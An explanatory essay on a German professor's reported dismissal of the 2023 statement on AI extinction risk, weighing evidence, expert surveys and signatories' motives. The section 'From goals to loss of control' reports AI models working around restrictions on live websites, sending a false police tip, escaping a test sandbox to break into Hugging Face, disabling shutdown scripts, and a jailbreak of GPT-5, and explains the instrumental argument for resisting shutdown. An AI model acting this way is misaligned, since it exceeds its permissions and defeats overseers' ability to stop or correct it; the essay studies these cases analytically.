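# Florian Gallwitz's dismissal of the 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI

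## The 2023 statement and Gallwitz's reply

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of human extinction from artificial intelligence (AI) alongside pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 researchers, executives and other professionals signed it, including the heads of several companies that build the most advanced AI systems. According to a second-hand account, Florian Gallwitz, a professor of media informatics at the Nuremberg Institute of Technology in Germany, dismissed the statement, arguing that such warnings lack a scientific basis and that the signatories' motives are suspect.

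Extinction risk, the chance that AI leads to the death of all humans, is easily confused with existential risk, a wider term that covers any permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. If everyone survived under a tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow, that would be an existential catastrophe but not an extinction. Heil opened a German interview with the science-fiction author Karl von Wendt by raising both possibilities, that AI might endanger the existence of all humanity or at least severely and lastingly limit its potential.

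Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches humans across the full range of cognitive tasks, and superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all of them. A speaker at the German Science Media Center's 2025 press briefing, *Sind Sprachmodelle ein Weg zu genereller künstlicher Intelligenz*, complained that people now use "AGI" for systems that merely handle many different tasks, which would be better called "general purpose AI". Neither AGI nor superintelligence appears in the CAIS statement, whose only technical term, if it counts as one, is "extinction".

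### The sentence and its preamble

The 22-word statement reads in full: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." The signatories gave no probability or date for extinction, did not explain how AI would cause it, and called for no specific action.

The signatories ranked a priority, which is a weaker claim than the one many readers saw in the news. The Center for AI Safety itself encouraged the stronger reading by describing the risk as "on Scale with Nuclear War" in the headline of its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). In *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*, Roose (2023) reported in the New York Times that the signatories wanted AI treated as a risk "on a par with" pandemics and nuclear wars, and also used the broader word "existential". But someone can think extinction from AI is much less likely than nuclear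 war and still sign the statement, believing that a smaller chance of a larger loss deserves comparable effort.

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) explained why its *Statement on AI Risk* was so brief in a short preamble above the list of names. Experts, journalists, policymakers and the public were already discussing many risks from AI, CAIS wrote, but people still found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe ones. The succinct statement was meant to overcome that obstacle. CAIS also wanted to create "common knowledge" of how many experts and public figures took those risks seriously. In philosophy and game theory, where the phrase comes from, a fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on. A long public list of names gives a researcher who privately worries about extinction, but expects colleagues to laugh, less reason to keep quiet.

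CAIS later changed the statement's preamble slightly. On the day of publication, DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) quoted it as referring to "AI's most severe risks"; a copy from October 2024 has "advanced AI's" instead of "AI's". The later wording is more careful, since few people had claimed that the systems on sale in 2023 could wipe out humanity.

The statement is therefore testimony. It contains no argument to check, so any weight it has comes from the people who signed it. A reader can discount testimony by questioning what the witnesses know or what they stand to gain, and the two grounds attributed to Gallwitz correspond to these questions.

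### Who signed

Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto and Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal are at the top of the list. Both have won the Turing Award, the best-known prize in computer science. Close behind them are the chief executives of three leading AI companies: Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Center for AI Safety staff sorted the names into "AI Scientists" and "Other Notable Figures". They listed Hassabis and Amodei with the academics as scientists, and Altman as a notable figure.

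CAIS kept the list open after publication, so some people on the October 2024 copy may have signed well after the first day. That copy lists many company staff, such as Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati of OpenAI and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft. It also lists many academics with only a university post beside their names, including Stuart Russell at Berkeley, Andrew Barto at Massachusetts and, in Germany, Frank Hutter at Freiburg. Some signatories appear with both a university and a company, such as Roger Grosse with the University of Toronto and Anthropic, and Elad Hazan with Princeton and Google DeepMind.

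The remaining names come from other fields and from public life. Bill Gates signed, as did the philosophers David Chalmers and Daniel Dennett and the former Estonian president Kersti Kaljulaid. The statement compares AI with pandemics and nuclear war, and people who work on those dangers signed too. Allison Macfarlane once chaired the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and Stephen Luby is a professor of infectious diseases at Stanford. Neither claims expertise in AI in the list, so their signatures are evidence only that people used to thinking about large-scale disasters did not find the comparison absurd.

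Writers described this mixed group differently. CAIS headed its press release "Top AI Scientists Warn", while The New York Times attributed the warning to "Industry Leaders" and DW, the German international broadcaster, to "Top AI executives". Each label fits part of the list. A reader would naturally ask about evidence if the warning seemed to come from scientists, and about commercial motives if it seemed to come from executives.

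In March 2023, more than 1,000 researchers and technology leaders asked AI labs in an open letter to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months (Goudarzi, 2023, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists). Good Morning America noted that the signers, including Elon Musk and Steve Wozniak, also wanted much more government oversight. The CAIS signatories did not ask for a pause or name any other measure, so their statement was much easier for the head of a company training such systems to sign.

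### What is known of the reply

Gallwitz's German title is Professor für Medieninformatik, which C3VOC, the video team for the Chaos Computer Club's events, translates as professor of computer science and media. Gallwitz's research background is closer to the subject than that title suggests. In *Stellungnahme zum Themenkomplex „Social Bots“*, a ten-page statement on automated accounts in social media, Gallwitz (2020) lists experience, gained years before ChatGPT, in pattern recognition and in building natural-language dialogue systems, or chatbots, both in academic research and for commercial use.

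No text in which Gallwitz comments on the CAIS statement has been found, nor has any remark by Gallwitz on AI from after June 2021. Such a text may well exist, because posts on X from 2023 onward and most of the German press have not been searched. The date, outlet and wording of the reply are therefore unknown, as are the reasons behind it and any later change of mind. Without those reasons, the two grounds are hard to judge, because "no scientific basis" could be a complaint about missing experiments or about forecasts that nobody has tested, and "suspect motives" could refer to money, fame or influence over regulation.

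Other German-speaking researchers discussed the wider subject in public that year. Jessica Heesen, Holger Hoos, Kristian Kersting and Marcus Liwicki were on the panel for the Science Media Center's *Ist KI auf dem Weg zur Superintelligenz* (2023), a briefing for journalists on 1 December. Gallwitz was not on the panel, and the panelists' views are not evidence of his.

### The critique of social bot research

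Gallwitz has publicly assessed another research field, the study of social bots, in detail. A social bot is usually defined as an automated social media account that poses as a person to sway opinion. In the late 2010s, many researchers and politicians believed that large numbers of these accounts existed and had affected the Brexit vote and the election of Donald Trump. In December 2018, the Berlin company Botswatch made headlines in Germany by claiming that social bots had produced 28 percent of the tweets on the United Nations migration pact. Gallwitz doubted the claim, and doubted it more when the company refused to name any of the accounts.

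Michael Kreil, a data journalist in Berlin, had raised similar objections a year earlier, and the two began to work together. Their opinion piece, *The Social Bot Fairy Tale*, appeared in June 2019 in Tagesspiegel Background, a German briefing service. It mainly criticised Botometer, a program that scores a Twitter account from zero to five for how much it resembles a bot. Many studies counted every account above 2.5 as a bot without checking further. Such a program learns from examples that people have labelled, and confirmed social bots were scarce. According to Gallwitz and Kreil, the developers trained it on old spam accounts, which they labelled as bots.

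To see how often the program went wrong, Gallwitz and Kreil ran it on groups of accounts whose owners were plainly human.

| Group | Accounts | Share that Botometer classed as bots |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts followed by the Tagesspiegel | 1,355 | 7 percent |
| Members of the German parliament | 515 | 12 percent |
| Nobel laureates | 68 | 10 percent |
| Staff of the news agency dpa | 396 | 33 percent |

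These error rates seriously undermine a study by Tobias Keller and Ulrike Klinger that relied on the program. They reported that 9.9 percent of roughly 838,000 followers of German party accounts, nearly 83,000, were social bots. But if Botometer wrongly flags one human in ten, it would report about 84,000 bots among 838,000 followers even if all of them were human, which is about the number the study found.

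It could also result from some bots and a somewhat lower error rate, so the comparison cannot show that bots were absent. Moreover, laureates and members of parliament are not typical party followers. A second check addressed that objection better. Gallwitz and Kreil tried to replicate a study of this type on followers of German parties, and Botometer flagged 270,000 of 520,000 accounts. They then examined a representative sample of 109 flagged accounts by hand. Gallwitz reports that none looked even remotely automated.

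If the sample was random and the checkers made no mistakes, finding no bots among 109 accounts is compatible, at the usual 95 percent confidence level, with a true share of bots of up to about 2.7 percent, or some 7,300 of the 270,000 accounts. Botometer is therefore unreliable for counting bots, since at least 97 of every 100 alarms were false, but the sample could have missed a few thousand bots. Gallwitz went further and concluded, after more than a year of searching, that social bots did not exist on Twitter at all.

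To check whether an account was a bot, Gallwitz read its tweets and above all its replies, looking for irony, comments on the day's news and signs that the user had understood somebody else. If doubt remained, Gallwitz wrote to the owner or looked for the person behind the name. One Canadian account that people had denounced as a bot because it tweeted so much belonged to a university-educated pensioner who used a real name and an accurate biography. Another Canadian accused of being a bot had a YouTube channel on which she appeared in person and made fun of the accusation.

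The bot researchers' answers reported here come mostly from their critics' accounts, which calls for some caution. Klinger maintained that programs controlled between 9 and 15 percent of all Twitter accounts, and that the active ones were often hard to recognise. When asked for examples, Keller gave four. Gallwitz and Kreil replied that German businesses ran all four, that none had anything to do with politics and that none seemed automated. In 2020 Gallwitz wrote that no author of a study had been able to name even one example, which is true only if he and Kreil were right about Keller's four.

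Other researchers fell back on one of two positions. Dirk Helbing of ETH Zurich suggested that unknown operators, such as intelligence services, might have technology far more advanced than anything public. Gallwitz thought this unworthy of serious discussion. No failed search could count against it. Others conceded that conversational bots probably did not exist but maintained that there must be simple ones that repeat slogans or retweet allies in bulk. Gallwitz had found none of those either, and argued that they would be pointless because dull, repetitive accounts lose followers.

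This last reply is the weakest part of the case because it depends on manipulators acting sensibly, which they don't always do. Gallwitz also accepted that Twitter still had numerous commercial spam accounts, many of them probably highly automated. The case also depends partly on the definition. In 2018 BuzzFeed exposed a network of about 70 fake accounts that praised homeopathy, but these did not meet the definition because they apparently never interacted automatically with real users.

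Gallwitz attacked the researchers as well as their methods. The 2020 statement leaves open how much of the field's output was due to incompetence and how much to deliberate deception, but says there are strong signs of deception in at least some publications. Gallwitz's main reason was that authors, when questioned, seemed to know that the accounts they had counted were not social bots. In the abstract of a talk on 30 December 2021, *The Rise and Fall of "Social Bot" Research*, Gallwitz (2021) called the methods "ridiculous, pseudoscientific" and accused researchers of withholding raw data to hide their failure. Gallwitz and Kreil published the data and code for their 2019 piece, so anyone could rerun the Botometer figures that support the criticism of the methods, but the charge of deception depends on how Gallwitz interpreted other people's silence.

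### Gallwitz on AI before ChatGPT

AI is relevant to these texts because a convincing social bot would need a good deal of it. In 2019 Gallwitz and Kreil found the idea of a program that debates current politics like a human "rather surprising", given that chatbots still struggled to make an appointment. In the 2020 statement, Gallwitz explained that once a chatbot accepts free text, the range of possible inputs becomes enormous, and even on a narrow topic developers need repeated user tests to get it under some control. Mitsuku, an award-winning chatbot of the time, contained 350,000 lines of code that its programmer had written over 13 years, yet it usually revealed that it was a bot at the first question of any depth. Gallwitz called a sensible political discussion with a chatbot "far from reality".

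Gallwitz drew one link between the two subjects, arguing in the statement that unrealistic ideas about AI had helped the belief in social bots to spread. He said that people vastly overestimated how well machines could converse and that many bot researchers lacked the most basic understanding of machine learning. The argument concerns chatbots in 2020 and does not cover extinction or AGI, so tracing his view of the CAIS statement to the bot research would be a guess.

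The account was a fair description of customer-service software in February 2020, and Gallwitz made no forecast in it. But Gallwitz's remark that machine learning was hardly any help in building systems that could cope with open-ended language has aged badly. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, acquired that ability through machine learning from very large amounts of text, and could discuss politics. Gallwitz also wrote that extending chatbots to broad subjects would take immense effort. That was right, though the effort went into data and computing power rather than more lines of code like Mitsuku's.

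## Whether warnings of extinction have a scientific basis

Gallwitz is said to have called the warning unscientific, which can mean several things because warnings rest on different kinds of evidence. Some rest on an observed frequency, as when insurers estimate the risk of house fires by counting past fires. Others rest on a causal mechanism, as when engineers who have never seen a certain type of bridge collapse work out how it might, and test the metal. Where counting and testing can't settle the question, people turn to the considered judgement of experts. Warnings of extinction from AI are better supported by some of these kinds of evidence than by others.

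Warnings of extinction from AI are not based on an observed frequency, because AI has never wiped out humanity, and nobody would be left to record it if it did. Some other threats to human survival have left traces. The academic review *Extinction of the human species* points to past cataclysms that might wipe out humans if they happened now, and geologists can estimate how often such events occur.

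The signatories' side correctly replies that past frequency is no guide to a risk without precedent. In 1960 there had never been a nuclear war between superpowers, but that was no reason to feel safe. Holger Hoos, an AI researcher at RWTH Aachen, similarly said at the Science Media Center's 2023 briefing that it would be foolish to start taking asteroids seriously only after finding one due to hit in three years. But this argument would support a warning about any invented catastrophe, much like the appeal to secret technology that Gallwitz dismissed in the dispute over social bots. A warning that can't draw on past frequency therefore needs to explain how the catastrophe would happen.

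### The missing route

Within days of the CAIS statement, Nello Cristianini, a professor of AI, objected that its signatories had given "no tangible scenario" for extinction. In an article republished as Freethink's *If we're going to label AI an "extinction risk"* (2023), he described them as reputable and well-meaning, and favoured reducing any risk. The Center for AI Safety's website listed eight broad kinds of risk, including manipulated news and oppressive regimes, but he saw an obvious connection with extinction only in the use of AI for weapons. Even there, he wrote, the main worry seemed to be chemical weapons, which are already banned. Two weeks before the statement, US senators had twice asked Sam Altman for a worst case, and Altman had spoken only of "significant harm to the world". Cristianini put the burden of proof on those giving the warning: "Extinction is a very specific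 event which calls for very specific explanations."

This is hard to answer as a criticism of the statement, and some of the statement's supporters conceded part of the point. In October 2023, Russell, Kahneman and colleagues (2023) warned of an irreversible loss of human control over AI, but acknowledged in their abstract that researchers did not agree on exactly how such risks arise. When Science published the paper the following May, as *Managing Extreme AI Risks Amid Rapid Progress* (2024), the abstract mentioned only a lack of consensus on how to manage them.

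Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), three researchers in Germany and Switzerland, later checked whether academic work had filled the gap. On 27 September 2024, they searched two large databases of journal articles, Scopus and Web of Science, for articles in English that combined AI with phrases such as "existential risk" or "human extinction", or that mentioned uncontrollable or rogue AI. They removed 45 duplicates from the 233 results, then narrowed the rest to 110 by reading the abstracts and to 81 by reading more closely. At least two of the three researchers read each of the 81.

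Bareis and colleagues found that a considerable proportion of the papers linked loss of control to consciousness, sentience or something similar, usually without showing how a machine would acquire it. One author expected AI to develop motives once it became aware of its own mortality. Many papers moved from AI to AGI without defining AGI properly. Others tried to calculate the future. One pair estimated that systems built on language models could bring the risk of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AGI down to about 0.05 percent. Almost nobody discussed the chips, money and politics on which AI depends. An exception was the philosopher David Thorstad, who argued that runaway growth in machine intelligence was an extraordinary claim needing extraordinary evidence, and pointed to slowing progress in hardware. Bareis and colleagues concluded that these futures were closer to "wishful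 worries" than to plausible developments that policymakers should prioritise.

The review is a serious criticism of how part of this literature argues, but it is hard to tell how large a part because the authors write "many" and "some" instead of giving counts. They acknowledge that the two databases do not cover all scientific views and that critics seem to publish elsewhere. Much of the technical evidence is probably published elsewhere too. A researcher who measures how often a model ignores an instruction has no particular reason to write "human extinction" in the paper, and may publish it at a conference or as a preprint. The search also predates the experiments and incidents of 2025 and 2026. The authors looked for hidden assumptions in the claims but did not test whether the claims were true. They think such futures can be neither proved nor disproved, only judged more or less plausible.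 That may be true of extinction as a whole, but researchers can test some of the steps towards it.

### From goals to loss of control

The signatories did not endorse any particular argument, but the best-known argument on their side does not require AI to be conscious. It begins with the claim that capable AI systems pursue goals, meaning only that they choose actions that lead to some result and try something else when an obstacle gets in the way. In May 2023, when most people knew AI as a chatbot that answered one message at a time, this claim was largely a forecast.

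The evaluation organisation METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in a skilled person's working time, that the model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that this figure was doubling about every 3.6 months on its tasks, which are mostly software. It had been about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. These results show how long a system can work towards a goal that somebody has set, but not which goals it would pursue if its training had gone wrong.

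German researchers argued about the vocabulary at *Große Sprachmodelle* (2026), a Science Media Center Germany press briefing on 25 August. Jonas Geiping, who works on AI safety in Tübingen, spoke of models being motivated to solve tasks. Kristian Kersting of TU Darmstadt objected that motivation implies self-interest and a kind of self-awareness, which nobody has shown models to have. Geiping was happy to drop the word, because describing what the system does was enough. Anne Lauscher of the University of Hamburg likewise separated autonomy from having a will of one's own. Kersting's objection counts against many of the papers in the Bareis review, but not against the thin sense of "goal".

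The argument's next claim is that training does not reliably determine those goals. Developers cannot write a rule into a neural network as they can into a tax program. Geiping explained that they instead train the model on many examples of how to behave and hope that it behaves similarly in new situations. Anthropic admitted, in a passage quoted in *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024), that no one yet knew how to train very powerful systems to be robustly helpful, honest and harmless.

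Some of the best evidence on this comes from Anthropic's own models. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026), the company reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. In most cases Claude had met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. Fortune described one such case in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (October 2026), in which Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site on unsolved murders. Anthropic called the overall impact minimal, but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

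Geiping suspected the training method. Over the past two years, developers have relied much more on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and receives a reward for solving them. Geiping said this makes models good at solving problems, but sometimes more focused on finishing a task than on staying within what is allowed. Developers cannot easily remove this tendency, because solving problems in unfamiliar situations is also what makes the models valuable. Lauscher added that alignment, the training meant to make models act as people intend, breaks down on inputs unlike those in training, such as requests in other languages. Adjusting a model can also have odd side effects. Researchers have found that training a model on insecure code may lead it to behave in racist ways.

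At the Science Media Center's 2025 briefing, Thilo Hagendorff of the University of Stuttgart called alignment a fairly successful technical enterprise so far. Hagendorff's group had used another AI model to try to get harmful information out of GPT-5. This was difficult, but they eventually obtained instructions for making Molotov cocktails, among other things. How to align systems smarter than people remained an open question, and Hagendorff considered work on it still very speculative.

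The next claim is that keeping power and avoiding shutdown help a system achieve most goals. Suppose a system has a chance *p* of reaching its goal if it keeps running and a smaller chance *q* if someone switches it off. If reaching the goal is worth *V* to it, staying on is worth *pV* and being switched off is worth *qV*. Since *p* is larger than *q*, staying on is worth more for any positive *V*, whether the goal is curing a disease or winning at chess. The same reasoning applies to money, computer access or anything else that raises *p*. Researchers call such things instrumental goals. The conclusion assumes that the system plans far enough ahead to take its own shutdown into account, and that it places no independent value on letting people correct it. Alignment researchers try to make the second assumption false.

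This argument has also been tested, sometimes by accident. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI models got out of a closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform on which developers share AI models. According to Geiping, they did so mainly to solve their test tasks, and internet access was an instrumental goal. A journalist at the briefing asked about notes that the models had left for their successors. Geiping gave a more mundane explanation, that the agents could name files and used the names to pass information to one another. Palisade Research, a nonprofit, tested resistance to shutdown directly in 2025. Some OpenAI models disabled a shutdown script to finish a set of maths problems, in some runs even after being told to allow the shutdown. This fits the argument, but a model that has learned to finish tasks no matter what would behave the same way.

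Kersting thought the public had drawn the wrong lesson from the escapes. If a car in a crash test drove through the wall and hit a spectator, people would ask about the safety precautions rather than marvel at the car's abilities. In many of the AI tests, safety precautions had been greatly reduced. The comparison is fair to the laboratories, and Geiping agreed that OpenAI could have used a more secure environment and had done little monitoring. But Geiping explained that half a year earlier, the idea that a model could break out of such an environment had not seriously come up. The environment was no longer secure enough because models had become more capable.

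Loss of control, in the sense that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their wishes, has not been observed. Geiping gave the example of a model that copies itself to a rented server and disappears from view. In August 2026 this was still hypothetical, "a question for the next year". According to Geiping, none of the recent incidents had caused damage, and better monitoring could deal with the weaknesses they had exposed.

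### From loss of control to extinction

Even a permanent loss of control would not necessarily kill anyone. At the 2023 briefing, Jessica Heesen, an ethicist at the University of Tübingen, discussed a common example in which someone asks an AI to find a cure for lung cancer and it kills all humans, since without humans there is no lung cancer. Heesen could not see how this would work and called it completely unrealistic. The example was meant to show how an instruction can go wrong. It does not explain how the AI would kill everyone, which is what Cristianini wanted explained.

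A small team at RAND, an American research organisation known for its work on nuclear strategy, looked for a way AI could cause human extinction. Michael Vermeer, who proposed the project, described the results in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (Scientific American, 2025). The team members, a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician, were all sceptical. Their hypothesis was that no one could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, numerous and widely spread. They then tried to disprove it. They did not count the collapse of civilisation as extinction, and they left aside whether an AI would want to kill everyone.

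| Route | What the team found |
|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Very unlikely to cause extinction, even with all of the 12,000-odd warheads. They could not irradiate all usable farmland, and would raise less ash than the impact that killed the dinosaurs. |
| Engineered pathogens | Plausible. A germ that killed 99.99 percent of people would leave over 800,000 alive, but a combination could probably come close to 100 percent. An AI would still have to reach the communities that isolated themselves. |
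| Climate change | Not through carbon dioxide. A few hundred megatons of much stronger greenhouse gases, less than the world's yearly output of plastic, would be enough to make the Earth uninhabitable. |

According to Vermeer, an AI would need four things to cause human extinction: the aim of doing so, control over key physical systems, the ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing, and the ability to keep operating after society collapsed. The team judged this immensely difficult but not impossible, and thought somebody might build such an AI, perhaps unintentionally.

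The RAND study, which appeared two years after the statement, is the closest thing to the specific explanation that Cristianini asked for. Sceptics can point out that nuclear war and ordinary global warming, two of the most familiar routes, would probably not cause extinction. Kersting made the related point in 2026 that a model that can explain how to bake a pizza still has no oven, and that governments can regulate access to the oven. The statement's supporters can reply that sceptics tried to rule out two other routes and could not. They can also dispute the first of the study's four conditions, that the AI must aim at extinction. In the argument from goals, an AI could cause extinction without aiming at it, just as a builder can kill the ants on a site without meaning to. The RAND team, however, held that none of its scenarios could happen by accident.

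The evidence for the mechanism has changed more than anything else since 2023, when it was an argument with little direct testing behind it. By December 2026 there was good evidence that AI systems pursue goals over long tasks, that training sometimes fails to keep them within limits, and that they sometimes seek access they were not meant to have. Nobody has observed a system that people could not stop, and the steps that would follow have been explored only in studies such as RAND's.

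Any probability of extinction estimated from this evidence would depend mostly on the untested steps. Suppose, for illustration, that every step up to a model's evading a restriction were certain and that two remained: people fail to regain control, and everyone dies as a result. If the chance of each could be anywhere between 1 and 50 percent, the chance of extinction would be between 0.01 and 25 percent. More evidence about website restrictions would hardly narrow that range. METR's figures concern tasks with known answers, and Anthropic's incidents involved barriers that nobody was actively defending, so neither measures how a far more capable system would fare against people trying to stop it.

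### The judgement of researchers

Estimates of the risk have to come from experts' judgment, and several surveys had collected them before the CAIS statement. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) cites a 2016 survey in which machine learning researchers gave a median probability of 5 percent to an "extremely bad" long-run outcome, such as human extinction. A 2022 survey of 738 experts also found a median of 5 percent. The signatories therefore had a basis in expert opinion in 2023, and Gallwitz's reported objection is weakest if it means that the warning came from a fringe.

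The largest survey came just afterwards, in late 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports answers from 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and in journals, about 15 percent of those reached. Each participant received one of three questions about extinction. One was how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median answer was 5 percent, but a minority gave very high figures, which raised the mean to 16.2 percent. Another was how likely humans' inability to control future advanced AI was to cause the same outcome, and the median was 10 percent. The third added a limit of 100 years to the first question, and the median was again 5 percent.

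These answers are inconsistent. Losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI advances could lead to extinction, so extinction by that route cannot be more likely than extinction from AI advances overall. Different people answered the different questions, and many of them probably chose round numbers, which can make a small shift look like a doubling. Even so, careful estimates should not depend this much on phrasing. All three questions also covered disempowerment, so the 5 percent is an estimate of existential risk, not of extinction alone. Because 85 percent of those contacted did not answer, people worried about AI may also be over-represented.

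Who is asked matters even more than how the question is worded. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that when the organisers of an event at Harvard asked their audience a similar question beforehand, the mean answer was 50.5 percent, about three times that of the researchers. The audience had chosen to attend, and the question differed slightly, so the result is weak evidence about the risk. But it does show how easily a group gathered around a subject can produce an alarming average, and the CAIS signatories were also self-selected.

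Experts also disagree among themselves. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99 percent, with the well-known AI researcher Yann LeCun, who considers it effectively zero. Its survey found that many AI experts were highly skilled in machine learning but had limited exposure to the central ideas of AI safety. This weakens both the appeal to large numbers of AI researchers and confident dismissals of the risk by AI researchers.

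The German briefings show how hard it is to predict even the near future of AI. In December 2023 Kersting did not expect to see AGI, broadly defined, within a lifetime, and worried that talk of it would distract from problems such as climate change. Hoos agreed that AGI was far off and that other problems were more urgent, but he wanted to ban research aimed at creating it, because a machine with human-level intelligence might soon surpass people and get around any safeguards. In August 2025 Hoos saw no way for language models to learn rigorous logical reasoning through scaling or incremental improvement. A year later, Geiping said that reinforcement learning had taken models from being unable to do mathematics to understanding it at university level, and that their current autonomy would have greatly surprised researchers a year earlier. Specialists who underestimated the next twelve months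 may also be wrong about extinction, in either direction. Nobody has a record of correct predictions about extinction that would help readers decide which specialist to trust.

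## What the signatories' motives can and cannot show

When no forecaster has a track record, people ask what the forecasters stand to gain. From the first day, some critics suspected that the CAIS statement was publicity for powerful products. Others suspected regulatory capture, in which firms shape the rules that govern them to their own advantage, and others saw a distraction from harms that AI already causes. The signatories said they signed because they were worried. Gallwitz's reported remark about suspect motives could fit any of the three suspicions.

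### The explanations offered in 2023

Two months before the statement, the technology columnist Brian Merchant wrote that for someone in Sam Altman's position, "apocalyptic doomsaying about the terrifying power of AI serves your marketing strategy," a line quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Prominent AI leaders warn of ‘risk of extinction’ from new technology* (2023). On this view, a product that might end the world must be very powerful, and companies afraid of falling behind will pay for it. Dylan Baker of the Distributed AI Research Institute, which campaigns for ethical AI, called the statement "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm" in Popular Science's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same*.

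The literary scholar Tobias Wilke made a similar argument in Germany that October. In *KI, DIE BOMBE*, Wilke (2023) argues that comparisons between AI and the atomic bomb usually serve to attract attention, and that they feed the hype because those who warn almost always also stress AI's boundless power to solve problems. Wilke also noticed that people from the big technology companies were setting the tone. This observation fits the CAIS statement better than the one about hype, since the statement is a single sentence that mentions no benefits of AI.

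The technology writer Alex Kantrowitz suspected regulatory capture. He pointed out that the Center for AI Safety's funding was opaque, and speculated that the media campaign might be linked to AI executives' calls for regulation. The Los Angeles Times cited the precedent of Facebook and other social media companies, which had asked for regulation and then had a say when lawmakers wrote it.

Émile Torres, a historian of ideas about human extinction, put the distraction argument most bluntly. In Salon's *Is AI really a threat on par with nuclear war?* (2023), Torres predicted that the signatories would never sign a document about harms that companies like OpenAI were already causing. The German columnist Sascha Lobo likewise warned that a focus on speculative future risks suited the AI companies. He called the scientists "useful idiots", as Heil and von Wendt discuss in their 2024 interview,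 meaning that they could be sincere and still serve the companies' interests.

Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, called the statement a "coming out" for people who had voiced such fears only in private, and said that present and future harms both deserved attention. Douglas Rushkoff, a media theorist, called the statement "a form of bluffing" but thought most of the signatories meant well.

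All of these explanations could be true at once, but we would expect different behavior from each. If the signatories wanted publicity, the warnings should come mainly from people with something to sell and stop when they start to hurt sales. If companies wanted regulatory capture, they should ask for rules that burden their rivals more than themselves. If they wanted a distraction, they should resist rules on present harms while calling for action on distant ones. And if the signatories were sincere, some of them should be willing to make sacrifices, and they should say much the same in private as in public.

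### What company heads asked of lawmakers

Two weeks before the statement, Altman asked the US Senate for an agency that would license the most powerful AI systems and could withdraw a licence. OpenAI also proposed an international body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. An established company can afford a licence more easily than a newcomer can, so the request fits the capture explanation. But the agency could also have stopped OpenAI's own products, so the request is not enough to tell whether that explanation is correct.

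OpenAI's record in Europe looks worse. Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, used European Commission documents to trace the company's lobbying on the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI. The Act reserves its strictest duties, including traceability and human oversight, for "high-risk" systems. In June 2022, three OpenAI employees told Commission officials that they feared general-purpose systems would fall into that category. In a white paper that September, the company argued that GPT-3, a predecessor of ChatGPT, was not high-risk in itself, although it could be used in high-risk ways. The company also asked lawmakers to drop an amendment on systems whose text or images could pass for human work, and to exempt uses such as drafting job descriptions and exam questions.

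OpenAI largely succeeded. The text that the European Parliament approved on 14 June 2023 omitted the amendment and imposed a shorter list of duties on makers of large general models. "They got what they asked for," said Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, a campaign group. In May, Altman had told reporters in London that OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if it could not comply, but he soon took this back. The company told Perrigo that it had commented at policymakers' request and supported the EU's goal of safe AI.

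This is good evidence that OpenAI looked after its commercial interests, as Microsoft and Google did in lobbying on the same law. It is weaker evidence about why Altman signed the CAIS statement. The white paper predates ChatGPT, and someone can fear extinction from future systems while thinking that a program for drafting exam questions needs no special oversight. The distraction explanation fits this evidence best, because OpenAI resisted duties on current uses while its chief executive called for an agency to oversee the most powerful systems. If Altman hoped to distract European lawmakers, though, he failed, since Parliament approved a text with duties on illegal content and copyright fifteen days after the statement.

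### Signatories with less to sell

Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the risks of AI. In *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers*, Meyer (2023) noted that Hinton had avoided criticising any company while he worked for one. A wish to advertise Google's products cannot explain his resignation. However, leaving was a smaller sacrifice for Hinton than it would have been for a young researcher, because he was near the end of a long career.

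Many other signatories had no stake in an AI company. Von Wendt counted more than 200 noted scientists on the list. The climate campaigner Bill McKibben signed even though the warning might draw attention away from his own cause. When Meyer asked about this, McKibben replied that he had watched the world ignore climate warnings 35 years earlier and hoped that it might deal with one of these challenges in time. Neither publicity for AI products nor capture explains why he signed, or why Laurence Tribe, a constitutional lawyer at Harvard, did.

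Academics can want fame and funding. Cheryl Rofer, a retired nuclear scientist, dismissed the statement as "a 'look at me' by software people." But a scientist can also win attention by calling a famous warning nonsense, so this suspicion applies to both sides. The suspicion about employers does too. Nobody from Meta signed in 2023, and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, later said Dario Amodei was being "intellectually dishonest" by warning about AGI while building such systems. But Meta would also have had to obey any new rules. Anyone who discounts Amodei's warnings because of where he works should discount LeCun's reassurances for the same reason.

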